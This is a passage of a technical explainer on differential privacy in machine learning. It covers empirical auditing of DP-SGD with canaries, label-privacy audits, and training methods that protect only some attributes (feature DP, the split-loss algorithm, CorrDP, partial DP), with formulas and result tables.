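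δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

If both error rates are 16%, then μ is about 2 and ε is about 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Without the bell-curve assumption, 2,500 runs could prove an ε of only about 6, even if the attack made no mistakes, so any higher audited value from that many runs depends on the assumption.

The assumption holds exactly for the crafted dataset with full batches, because the attacker sees a constant plus normal noise. Modi and colleagues have shown that it can fail at low sampling rates.

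### Results on real data

With the crafted dataset, the audited ε was above the add/remove ε and close to the substitution ε at all three sampling rates tested (1, 0.25 and 0.0625). Each estimate used 25,000 simulated runs of 500 steps. The larger substitution ε therefore reflects leakage that an attacker can measure for the worst-case pair.

The other canaries require training real models. Pradhan and colleagues trained 2,500 for each audit, half with each version of the canary. They fine-tuned the last layer of ViT-B-16, an image model pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and a linear layer on top of Sentence-BERT, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They also trained a small network from scratch on shopping records.

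| | CIFAR-10 | SST-2 | Purchase100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 500 images | 5,000 sentences labelled by sentiment | 50,000 shopping records |
| Model | Last layer of ViT-B-16 | Linear layer on Sentence-BERT | Three-layer network from scratch |
| Steps | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Sampling rates | 1, 0.25, 0.0625 | 1, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.0625 |
| Crafted gradient exceeded the add/remove ε | Yes | Yes | Yes |
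| Input-space canaries exceeded it | Yes, at high sampling rates | Yes, in some cases | No |

The crafted gradient gave the highest audited values on all three datasets, close to the substitution ε. The paper plots these values but doesn't list them. In the full-batch calculation, the add/remove ε is 4.4 when the substitution ε is 10, so an audited value between the two would exceed the add/remove limit but not the substitution limit.

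Planted records did worse than planted gradients, especially late in training and at low sampling rates. Pradhan and colleagues conclude in their slides that the violations are stronger for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. The experiments don't isolate the reason. The Purchase100 network started from random weights, while the fine-tuned models always started from the same ones. It was also trained with a different optimiser, DP-Adam, on 100 times as many records as the CIFAR-10 experiment used, and never with full batches.

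Pradhan and colleagues write that add/remove accounting "does suffice" against input-space canaries on Purchase100, which is true of the canaries they tried. On the same network, the planted gradient leaked almost as much as the substitution ε allows, so substitution accounting isn't too pessimistic for a stronger attacker. A better-designed record might also leak more than those canaries did.

On CIFAR-10, raising the clipping norm from 1 to 10 weakened the audits that used the crafted input and the natural record, because the trainer added more noise but those gradients did not grow in proportion. The audits that used the mislabelled record and the crafted gradient were less affected. At q = 0.0625, the audited ε was still rising when the number of models reached 2,500, so the low values at that rate are partly due to using too few models.

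### How far a new label moves the gradient

In logistic regression, changing the label reverses the gradient's direction. With more than two classes, the change in direction is usually smaller. When only the last layer is trained, the gradient for the weights of class k is the record's features, as computed by the frozen network, multiplied by the prediction error for that class. The error is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for every other class. Changing the label doesn't change the features, so the angle between the gradients for the old and new labels equals the angle between their error vectors.

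If the model considers K classes equally likely, the cosine of this angle is −1/(K − 1). When both gradients are long enough to be clipped, the distance between them is

C · √(2K/(K − 1)).

This distance is 2C for two classes, 1.73C for three and 1.49C for ten. With ten classes it can still reach 2C later, if the model comes to divide its probability between just two of them and the substitution switches the label from one to the other. The search for the label with the lowest cosine similarity always selects the class with the highest predicted probability, excluding the original label.

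In the full-batch example, a movement of 1.49C at every step corresponds to an ε of about 7, well below the substitution ε of 10 but above the add/remove ε of 4.4. Changing the label can therefore exceed the add/remove limit even when it doesn't reverse the gradient.

### Audits of label privacy

Earlier label audits tested methods that protect only the label, most of which don't use DP-SGD. In *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021), the auditor gives one training image one of two randomly chosen wrong labels, and the attacker guesses which. Because both labels are wrong and equally likely, knowing what the image shows doesn't help the attacker. The paper compared two methods at the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. One of them, ALIBI, had a much lower proven ε, which means a stronger privacy guarantee, but it was clearly easier to attack.

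In *BLIA*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025) flipped half the labels in a set of canaries and attacked binary classifiers using only the finished model's confidence and loss. The attacks guessed more than 50% of the labels correctly, whether or not the trainer had randomised the labels for privacy. Success above chance shows that the models retain some information about individual labels, but not that their privacy loss exceeds a stated ε.

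Both designs alter the training data, which is expensive in a large production system. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, avoid this by running the test after ordinary training:

1. The auditor trains a reference model on separate data from roughly the same source.
2. For each training record, the reference model's predicted probabilities supply a random alternative label.
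3. A coin toss decides whether the attacker sees the real training label or the alternative.
4. The attacker guesses which one he has been given, and may skip records about which he is unsure.

The coin toss makes the attacker's baseline accuracy 50% for every record. Without it, an attacker could guess correctly about 97% of the time on some advertising data by always answering "no click".

The attacker's score for a label depends on how much more likely the label is under the target model than under the reference model. The score also gives more weight to labels that are unlikely under the reference model, because the alternative label probably differs from the real one in those cases.

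Kalemaj and colleagues applied the test to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200,000 records from Criteo's advertising data, where 3% of users clicked. The table shows the range of audited ε across several label-privacy methods.

| Claimed ε | CIFAR-10 | Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 2.13–2.53 | 1.31–1.60 |
| 10 | 1.86–2.22 | – |
| 8 | – | 1.26–1.48 |
| 4 | – | 1.04–1.28 |
| 2 | – | 0.52–0.75 |
| 1 | 0.43–0.90 | 0.34–0.61 |
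| 0.1 | – | 0.06 |

The model in the first row has no privacy protection and so no finite ε, yet its audited ε is at most 2.53. An audited ε near 2 at a claimed ε of 10 is therefore weak evidence that a method protects labels better than the claimed ε guarantees, since the audit barely distinguishes that method from no protection. The audit's statistical method can itself be accurate, as it was on synthetic data with directly randomised labels, where the audited ε was close to the true ε for values between 1 and 4.

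Kalemaj and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can also overestimate leakage if the alternative labels are unrealistic. On CIFAR-10, the reference model sometimes produces the label "truck" for a picture of a cat. The target model may give "truck" a low probability because of what it learned from other cats, even if it has not memorised this one's label. The theorem allows for such discrepancies, but the reported figures assume there are none. In a synthetic test, a discrepancy of one percentage point reduced the provable ε almost to zero.

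These values aren't directly comparable with those of Pradhan and colleagues, because Kalemaj and colleagues use a label version of add/remove adjacency. It compares a run on the real label with one in which a simulator fills in the label without seeing it. Changing one specific label to another takes two such steps, so the same conversion to 2ε applies.

### One ordinary attribute

Of the canaries Pradhan and colleagues use, only the mislabelled record changes a single attribute. The crafted input keeps the label but can change every pixel, and the natural record can change both. None of them tests how much DP-SGD leaks about a patient's age or smoking status when the rest of the record stays the same.

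For some fine-tuned models, a calculation can partly fill this gap. When only the last layer of a two-class model is trained, changing an attribute other than the label can't change the sign of the prediction error, so the gradient turns by the same angle as the features from the frozen network. Suppose changing one word in a sentence gives features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the originals. If both gradients are clipped, they end up 0.45C apart. In the full-batch example, a difference of that size at every step corresponds to an ε of about 1.8, while changing the sentence's label corresponds to 10. The add/remove ε of 4.4 is too low for the label change and more than twice as high as necessary for the word change.

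Measuring such small effects by attack would take many more models. The scores published by Cherubin and colleagues imply that changing one purchase typically moves the clipped gradient by about 8% of 2C for the most exposed customer in a batch. In the same full-batch example, this shift gives a true ε of about 0.6 and an attack success rate of 53%. An audit with 2,500 models would typically prove a lower bound on ε of less than 0.1, and proving even half of the true μ would take about 7,500 models. An audit of an ordinary attribute at the usual scale could therefore report almost no leakage whether the true ε was 0.6 or zero.

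The observational design could reduce the computation required, because it tests thousands of records against one trained model. Kalemaj and colleagues prove their theorem for any protected attribute, but their experiments cover only labels. To audit smoking status, the hospital would train a second model to predict smoking from the other fields, then show the attacker either the recorded value or a predicted one.

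## Training methods that protect only some attributes

Suppose the hospital wants to hide only whether each patient smokes. Ordinary DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to C, the maximum length of a patient's whole gradient, although much of that gradient may come from a diagnosis and other attributes that the attacker knows. Several training methods treat the known attributes as public and are designed to add only as much noise as is needed to protect the secret ones.

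### Feature differential privacy

Mahloujifar and colleagues call their version *feature differential privacy*. A function Ψ returns the public part of a record. Two datasets are neighbours if one contains a record x where the other contains x′, all other records are the same, and

Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′).

The usual differential privacy inequality must hold for every such pair. If Ψ returns everything except smoking, this is attribute adjacency for smoking. Ψ can also return part of a single field, such as a photograph of a car with the licence plate covered.

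An add/remove version is harder to define, because removing a record would remove its public part too. Mahloujifar and colleagues compare real training with a *simulator* that has only the public part of one record but all the other records in full. If nobody can tell the simulator's output from the real model, the model reveals little about the secret part. Ordinary add/remove privacy implies this version with the same ε, since a simulator can ignore the public part and train without the record. As with label privacy, the guarantee converts to 2ε when one secret value replaces another.

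The definition limits attribute inference because the simulator is not given the secret. The attacker's success rate is therefore still at most 1 − f(b), where f is the privacy curve and b is now the best success rate possible from the public attributes alone. For example, if the public attributes already allow 80% correct guesses about smoking, the limit after one full-batch step at σ = 1 is 97%.

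Feature differential privacy does not limit how much can be revealed about whether someone is in the dataset. If smoking status is the only protected attribute, a hospital could publish every patient's name, address and diagnosis and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a photograph of the Batmobile, whose owner is easy to identify even with the licence plate covered.

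### The split-loss algorithm

To use the public attributes, the trainer needs a second loss, the *public loss*, that depends only on them and is close to the real loss. One way to get it is to replace the secret attributes with zeros or random numbers and compute the ordinary loss. The *private loss* is the real loss minus the public loss. Since the two add up to the real loss, the split alone doesn't change what the model learns.

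1. The trainer draws a batch at random, including each record independently with probability q.
2. For every record in it, the trainer computes the gradient of the private loss and clips it to length C.
3. The trainer averages these gradients over the expected batch size and adds noise in proportion to C.
4. The trainer draws a second batch independently of the first and computes the average gradient of the public loss, without noise.
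5. The trainer adds the two results and updates the parameters.

In the logistic regression example, the public loss could treat every patient as a non-smoker. If the healthy patient doesn't smoke, this loss is exactly right for him and his private gradient is zero. If he does smoke, his private gradient has length 0.50, compared with 1.19 for his whole gradient. The trainer could then lower C from 1 to 0.5 without clipping his private gradient, which would halve the noise at the same σ.

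The split changes the length of the vector that the trainer clips, but it doesn't reduce the effect of smoking on the unclipped gradient. Both versions of the record have the same public gradient, which cancels in the subtraction, so the distance is 0.50 with or without the split. For a neural network, clipping again supplies the limit, so nobody has to calculate how far smoking can move the gradient. The method therefore leaves the problem of finding an attribute's sensitivity unsolved, but it makes a lower C practical, provided the public loss is a good approximation.

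If a yes-or-no attribute is filled in with one of its two values, the private gradient is zero for patients with that value, in any network, and has norm at most C for the others. Changing the attribute then moves the clipped gradient by at most C, so an add/remove ε is valid for the change. With an attribute such as age, two private gradients can still point in opposite directions, so the limit is 2C.

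#### Why one batch is not enough

Using the same batch for both losses would save work, but it would lose the privacy benefit of sampling. The public gradients have no noise of their own, and the noise for the private ones may be too small to hide them. In our example, the patient's public gradient has length 0.81. With C = 0.05 and σ = 1, that is 16 times the standard deviation of the noise along its direction, so an attacker who knows the public attributes could tell which batches included him.

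Privacy would be much weaker if the attacker knew which batches included a patient. With q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 10,000 steps, a patient enters about 100 batches. If the attacker knows which ones, distinguishing a run with a private contribution of length C from one without it is like distinguishing two bell curves 10 standard deviations apart. If he doesn't know, the distance is only about 1.3 standard deviations. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that sampling may not improve ε at all when only some attributes are protected. Their example is a procedure that releases the public attributes of every sampled record and a randomised version of the secret one.

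If the public and private batches are sampled independently, the public gradient contains no information about who was in the private batch. The public batch can be the whole dataset. The trainer can also run any number of extra steps on the public loss without affecting ε.

### Labels in logistic regression

When only the label is secret, the split has a simple formula for logistic regression with k classes and a separate list of weights for each. Suppose the input x has length at most 1, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is x(p − y)ᵀ, and its length is the length of x times the length of p − y. The length of p − y approaches √2 when the model assigns almost all the probability to one wrong class.

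The public part, xpᵀ, doesn't involve the label, and the private part, −xyᵀ, has length at most 1. The maximum length falls from √2 to 1, so the trainer can use 29% less noise for the same ε. The noise term in the convergence bound of Mahloujifar and colleagues is proportional to the variance of the noise, so it halves.

Changing the label from one class to another moves both the whole gradient and its private part by √2 times the length of x. Adding the maximum lengths of the vectors before and after the change gives a limit of 2√2 without the split and 2 with it, while the true maximum is √2. The split lowers the limit because the private part is shorter than the whole gradient, but it doesn't change the label's actual effect.

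The model in the hospital example outputs a single probability p, and its gradient (p − y)x is never longer than x. The private part −yx can be as long as x, so splitting the gradient doesn't lower the maximum length. Clipping only the private part can also introduce a new bias. Suppose every patient's x has length 3 and includes an intercept, and C = 1. The public part px keeps its full length, but clipping shrinks the private part of each diseased patient's gradient to a third of its length. Without noise, training would settle where the average predicted probability is a third of the true disease rate.

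Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that clipping upsets the balance between the two parts, so they multiply the noisy private gradient by a factor α that they tune by experiment. In this example, α = 3 would restore the balance but also triple the noise, so the trainer could just as well have set C = 3.

### How much the public attributes helped

The most striking results are for image-generating diffusion models. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained them on animal faces from AFHQ and bedroom pictures from LSUN, and treated a blurred copy of each image as public. The table gives the FID score, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

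| Training method | AFHQ, ε = 8 | LSUN, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without privacy | 25.2 | 26.5 |
| Blurred images only | 149.1 | 264.2 |
| DP-SGD from scratch | 286.7 | – |
| Blurred images first, then DP-SGD | 115.5 | 42.4 |
| Blurred images first, then split loss | 101.9 | 43.2 |

On AFHQ, the score fell from 286.7 to 101.9, and the model produced recognisable faces where DP-SGD had produced none. Ordinary DP-SGD reached 115.5 when it also started with the blurred images, so most of the gain came from that starting point. The split-loss method also discarded blurry outputs at the end, which may explain part of its remaining lead. On LSUN, with three million training images, the split-loss method did slightly worse than DP-SGD from the same starting point.

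The split itself helped much more on Purchase100, where the model classifies shoppers. Mahloujifar and colleagues treated the label and 100 of the 600 attributes as public and filled in the other 500 with random numbers to compute the public loss. Their method reached 24.2% accuracy at ε = 4 and 46.8% at ε = 8. Pre-training on the public attributes before using DP-SGD gave 9.2% and 24.6%, little better than DP-SGD alone.

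On Criteo's advertising data, the 13 numerical attributes and the label were public, and the gain over DP-SGD was small. The secret categorical attributes alone gave about 74% accuracy, and adding the numerical ones raised this only to 75%, so the public loss contained little useful information. The best method on this data was ten passes of public pre-training followed by a few steps of plain DP-SGD, without the split.

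*Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses public attributes without splitting the loss, in a setting where the label and some attributes are secret. The method first trains on the public attributes with randomised labels, using a loss adjusted to correct for the false labels on average. It then trains the full model with DP-SGD. The first phase uses 60% of the total ε, up to a maximum of 3, and the second uses the rest. On three advertising datasets, the two phases together were more accurate than either alone over a wide range of ε. The second phase clips whole gradients and gains nothing from some attributes being public, so the benefit comes from a better starting point, as it mostly did on AFHQ.

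### Noise based on correlation

Feature differential privacy gives public attributes no protection, even if they help predict the secret ones. *CorrDP*, the method proposed in *Integrating Feature Correlation in Differential Privacy with Applications in DP-ERM*, gives them partial protection. For neighbouring datasets D and D′, it replaces e^ε in the usual inequality with

e^(ε/d(D, D′)),

where d is between 0 and 1. If a secret attribute changes, d is 1 and the ordinary guarantee applies. If only public attributes change, d measures how much the change would alter one's beliefs about the secret ones, using the total variation between the two distributions.

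Suppose two thirds of miners smoke and one third of office workers do, and occupation is the only public attribute. The total variation distance d between the smoking distributions of the two occupations is 1/3, so the definition allows a change of occupation three times the ε it allows a change in smoking status. With ε = 1, output probabilities can change by a factor of up to e for smoking and e³, about 20, for occupation. If smoking and occupation were unrelated, d would be zero and the definition would not protect occupation at all.

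In a linear model, each attribute has its own weight, so the trainer can add a different amount of noise to each one. Weights for secret attributes receive the full amount. For a public attribute's weight, the trainer multiplies the noise variance by the larger of the attribute's total variation and (m_s/m)², where m_s of the m attributes are secret. The minimum of (m_s/m)² is necessary because changing a secret attribute also slightly changes the gradient for the public attributes' weights.

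With enough weakly correlated public attributes, the bound on the extra training loss caused by the noise improves by a factor of √(m/m_s), ignoring constants and logarithms, where m is the total number of attributes and m_s is the number of secret ones. With 10 secret attributes out of 100, the factor is about 3.2. This improvement requires the total variations of the 90 public attributes to sum to a number on the order of 10, an average of around 0.1 each.

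#### The assumptions about the gradient

CorrDP's guarantee requires more than clipping. The slope of the loss and the lengths of the inputs and weights must be bounded, and the label must stay the same, since a new label changes every coordinate of the gradient. The most restrictive condition is that changing an attribute must mainly affect its own coordinate of the gradient, and change every other coordinate by at most a constant divided by m.

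Logistic regression satisfies this condition if every weight is at most of order 1/m. With 100 attributes, no single attribute can then have much influence on the prediction, which is a serious restriction if, for example, smoking strongly predicts lung disease. Another version of the condition drops the limits on inputs and weights but still requires the effect on other coordinates to shrink as 1/m.

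For neural networks, CorrDP reduces the noise only in the first layer, where weights still belong to particular attributes, and it makes the same assumption there. That assumption can fail, as it did in the two-unit network with hand-picked weights. Changing smoking turned one unit off and the other on, which changed the gradient by 0.71 for each of the nine other attributes' weights in both units. The change would be just as large with more attributes and suitably rescaled weights.

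The trainer must also know the correlations. Estimating them from the patients' records can leak information and makes the noise level depend on the data. Dividing by a private batch size causes the same kind of problem. CorrDP adds a safety margin to each estimate, and a proof accounts for the leak if the estimates are accurate and stable enough, but δ doubles. According to the paper, the estimation can take a lot of computation when there are many attributes.

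#### Results

CorrDP was more accurate than standard DP-SGD on synthetic data and on four real datasets. On the Adult census data, its accuracy was less than four points below the 83% reached by ordinary training, for ε between 0.2 and 0.5. It also did better than a method that adds no noise to the public attributes' weights. CorrDP adds more noise than that method, so chance or tuning may explain differences of this size.

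CorrDP did substantially better than standard DP-SGD on data about credit-card customers, even though 19 of the 23 attributes are secret and √(m/m_s) is therefore only 1.1. The noise formula given for the experiments omits the minimum (m_s/m)², which would be 0.68 with one weight per attribute. If the estimated correlations were below 0.68, the experiment used less noise than the theorem requires.

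CorrDP's extra protection helps only against an attacker who doesn't know the public attributes. An attacker who knows that a patient is a miner can use the statistics about miners regardless of what the model reveals about the patient's occupation.

### What each definition holds fixed

Related definitions differ mainly in which parts of a record stay the same between neighbouring datasets.

| Definition | What stays fixed | What may change |
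|---|---|---|
| Label differential privacy | Every attribute except the label | The label |
| Selective differential privacy | The ordinary words of a text | Words that a detector marks as sensitive |
| Feature differential privacy | Whatever Ψ returns | The rest of the record |
| Partial differential privacy, per attribute | All attributes but one, whichever it is | That one attribute |
| CorrDP | The label, and either the secret or the public attributes | The other group, with a looser limit if it is public |

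*Selective differential privacy* protects items such as names and addresses in the training data of language models. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that it covers only replacement and doesn't benefit from sampling. Its protection also depends on the detector that finds these items, since a name the detector misses counts as public.

One method for achieving *label differential privacy* does not depend on gradients. The trainer randomises the labels before training, and the guarantee then holds for any model. For a yes-or-no label and ε = 1, the trainer keeps the true label with 73% probability and otherwise reverses it. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes this local form of label privacy from the weaker central form, which limits only what the finished model reveals. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021) reduces the damage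 from randomisation by choosing only among the labels that were most likely beforehand. *RPWithPrior* (2026) similarly draws replacements for numerical labels from an interval chosen with prior information.

*Partial differential privacy* keeps every attribute secret but measures the protection of each one separately. In *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) allow a privacy loss of ε₀ for each attribute that changes. For some statistics, they can calculate exactly how much changing one attribute can affect the result, which isn't possible with DP-SGD. For example, a hospital might publish, for every pair among 100 yes-or-no attributes, the share of patients who have both. Each attribute appears in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so changing a whole record can move the list of shares √50, or about seven, times as far as changing one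 attribute. With the same noise, ε₀ is therefore about seven times smaller than the ε for the whole record.

These methods cover certain statistics, histograms and a type of linear classifier, where the queries or the learning task have a known structure. They don't include a per-attribute version of DP-SGD for neural networks.

### Predicting secrets from public attributes

An attacker may be able to infer a secret attribute from the public ones even if the model has learned almost nothing from the individual record. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* by using models to predict the labels of their own training images. One CIFAR-10 model trained with a label-privacy ε of 0.1 correctly predicted 86.9% of the secret training labels. They also proved that no ε above zero can guarantee a limit below 100% on the accuracy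 of such attacks for every dataset.

The same model was 87.6% accurate on new images, so its success on the training images is no sign that it memorised them. It had used prior information about likely labels from outside the training data. Without that information, the same method scored only about 16%. Wu and colleagues argue that the right baseline is the best prediction anyone could make from the public attributes without seeing the training labels. Label privacy limits the improvement over this baseline to

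1 − 2/(1 + e^ε),

which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 at ε = 1. On advertising data where most people don't click, an attack guessed almost 97% of labels correctly and still did worse than the baseline.

This answers the objection about the differential privacy guarantee, but someone may still be able to infer the secret attribute from the public ones. If the public attributes include a prescription for nicotine patches, for example, hiding the smoking field achieves little. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* therefore distinguishes tasks where the other attributes determine the label, such as naming the animal in a photograph, from tasks where the outcome is uncertain, such as predicting whether someone will click on an advertisement. Label privacy is mainly useful for the second kind.

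The choice of public attributes also creates a risk that ordinary differential privacy avoids. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that an error in a licence-plate detector could expose a plate, and they advise practitioners not to copy the choice of public attributes in their experiments. They also argue that partial protection may improve privacy overall, because trainers who find the drawbacks of full protection too great often choose a very high ε or use no formal method.

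### Comparing values of ε

An ε for one attribute can be much smaller than an ε for a whole record without giving more protection. In the framework of Ghazi and colleagues, ε₀ = 1 for each of ten attributes guarantees only ε = 10 for the whole record, and ε = 3 against an attacker interested in three of the attributes. The true values may be lower, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

A feature differential privacy guarantee cannot be converted in this way, because it does not limit leakage of the public part. Mahloujifar and colleagues plot its results beside those of ordinary DP-SGD at the same ε, but state that the comparison is meaningful only for inference of the secret attributes. For that purpose the two guarantees give the same limit. On AFHQ, ε = 8 limits what the model reveals about the sharp details of a training image to someone who already has the blurred copy. The model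 could reproduce the blurred copy without violating the guarantee.
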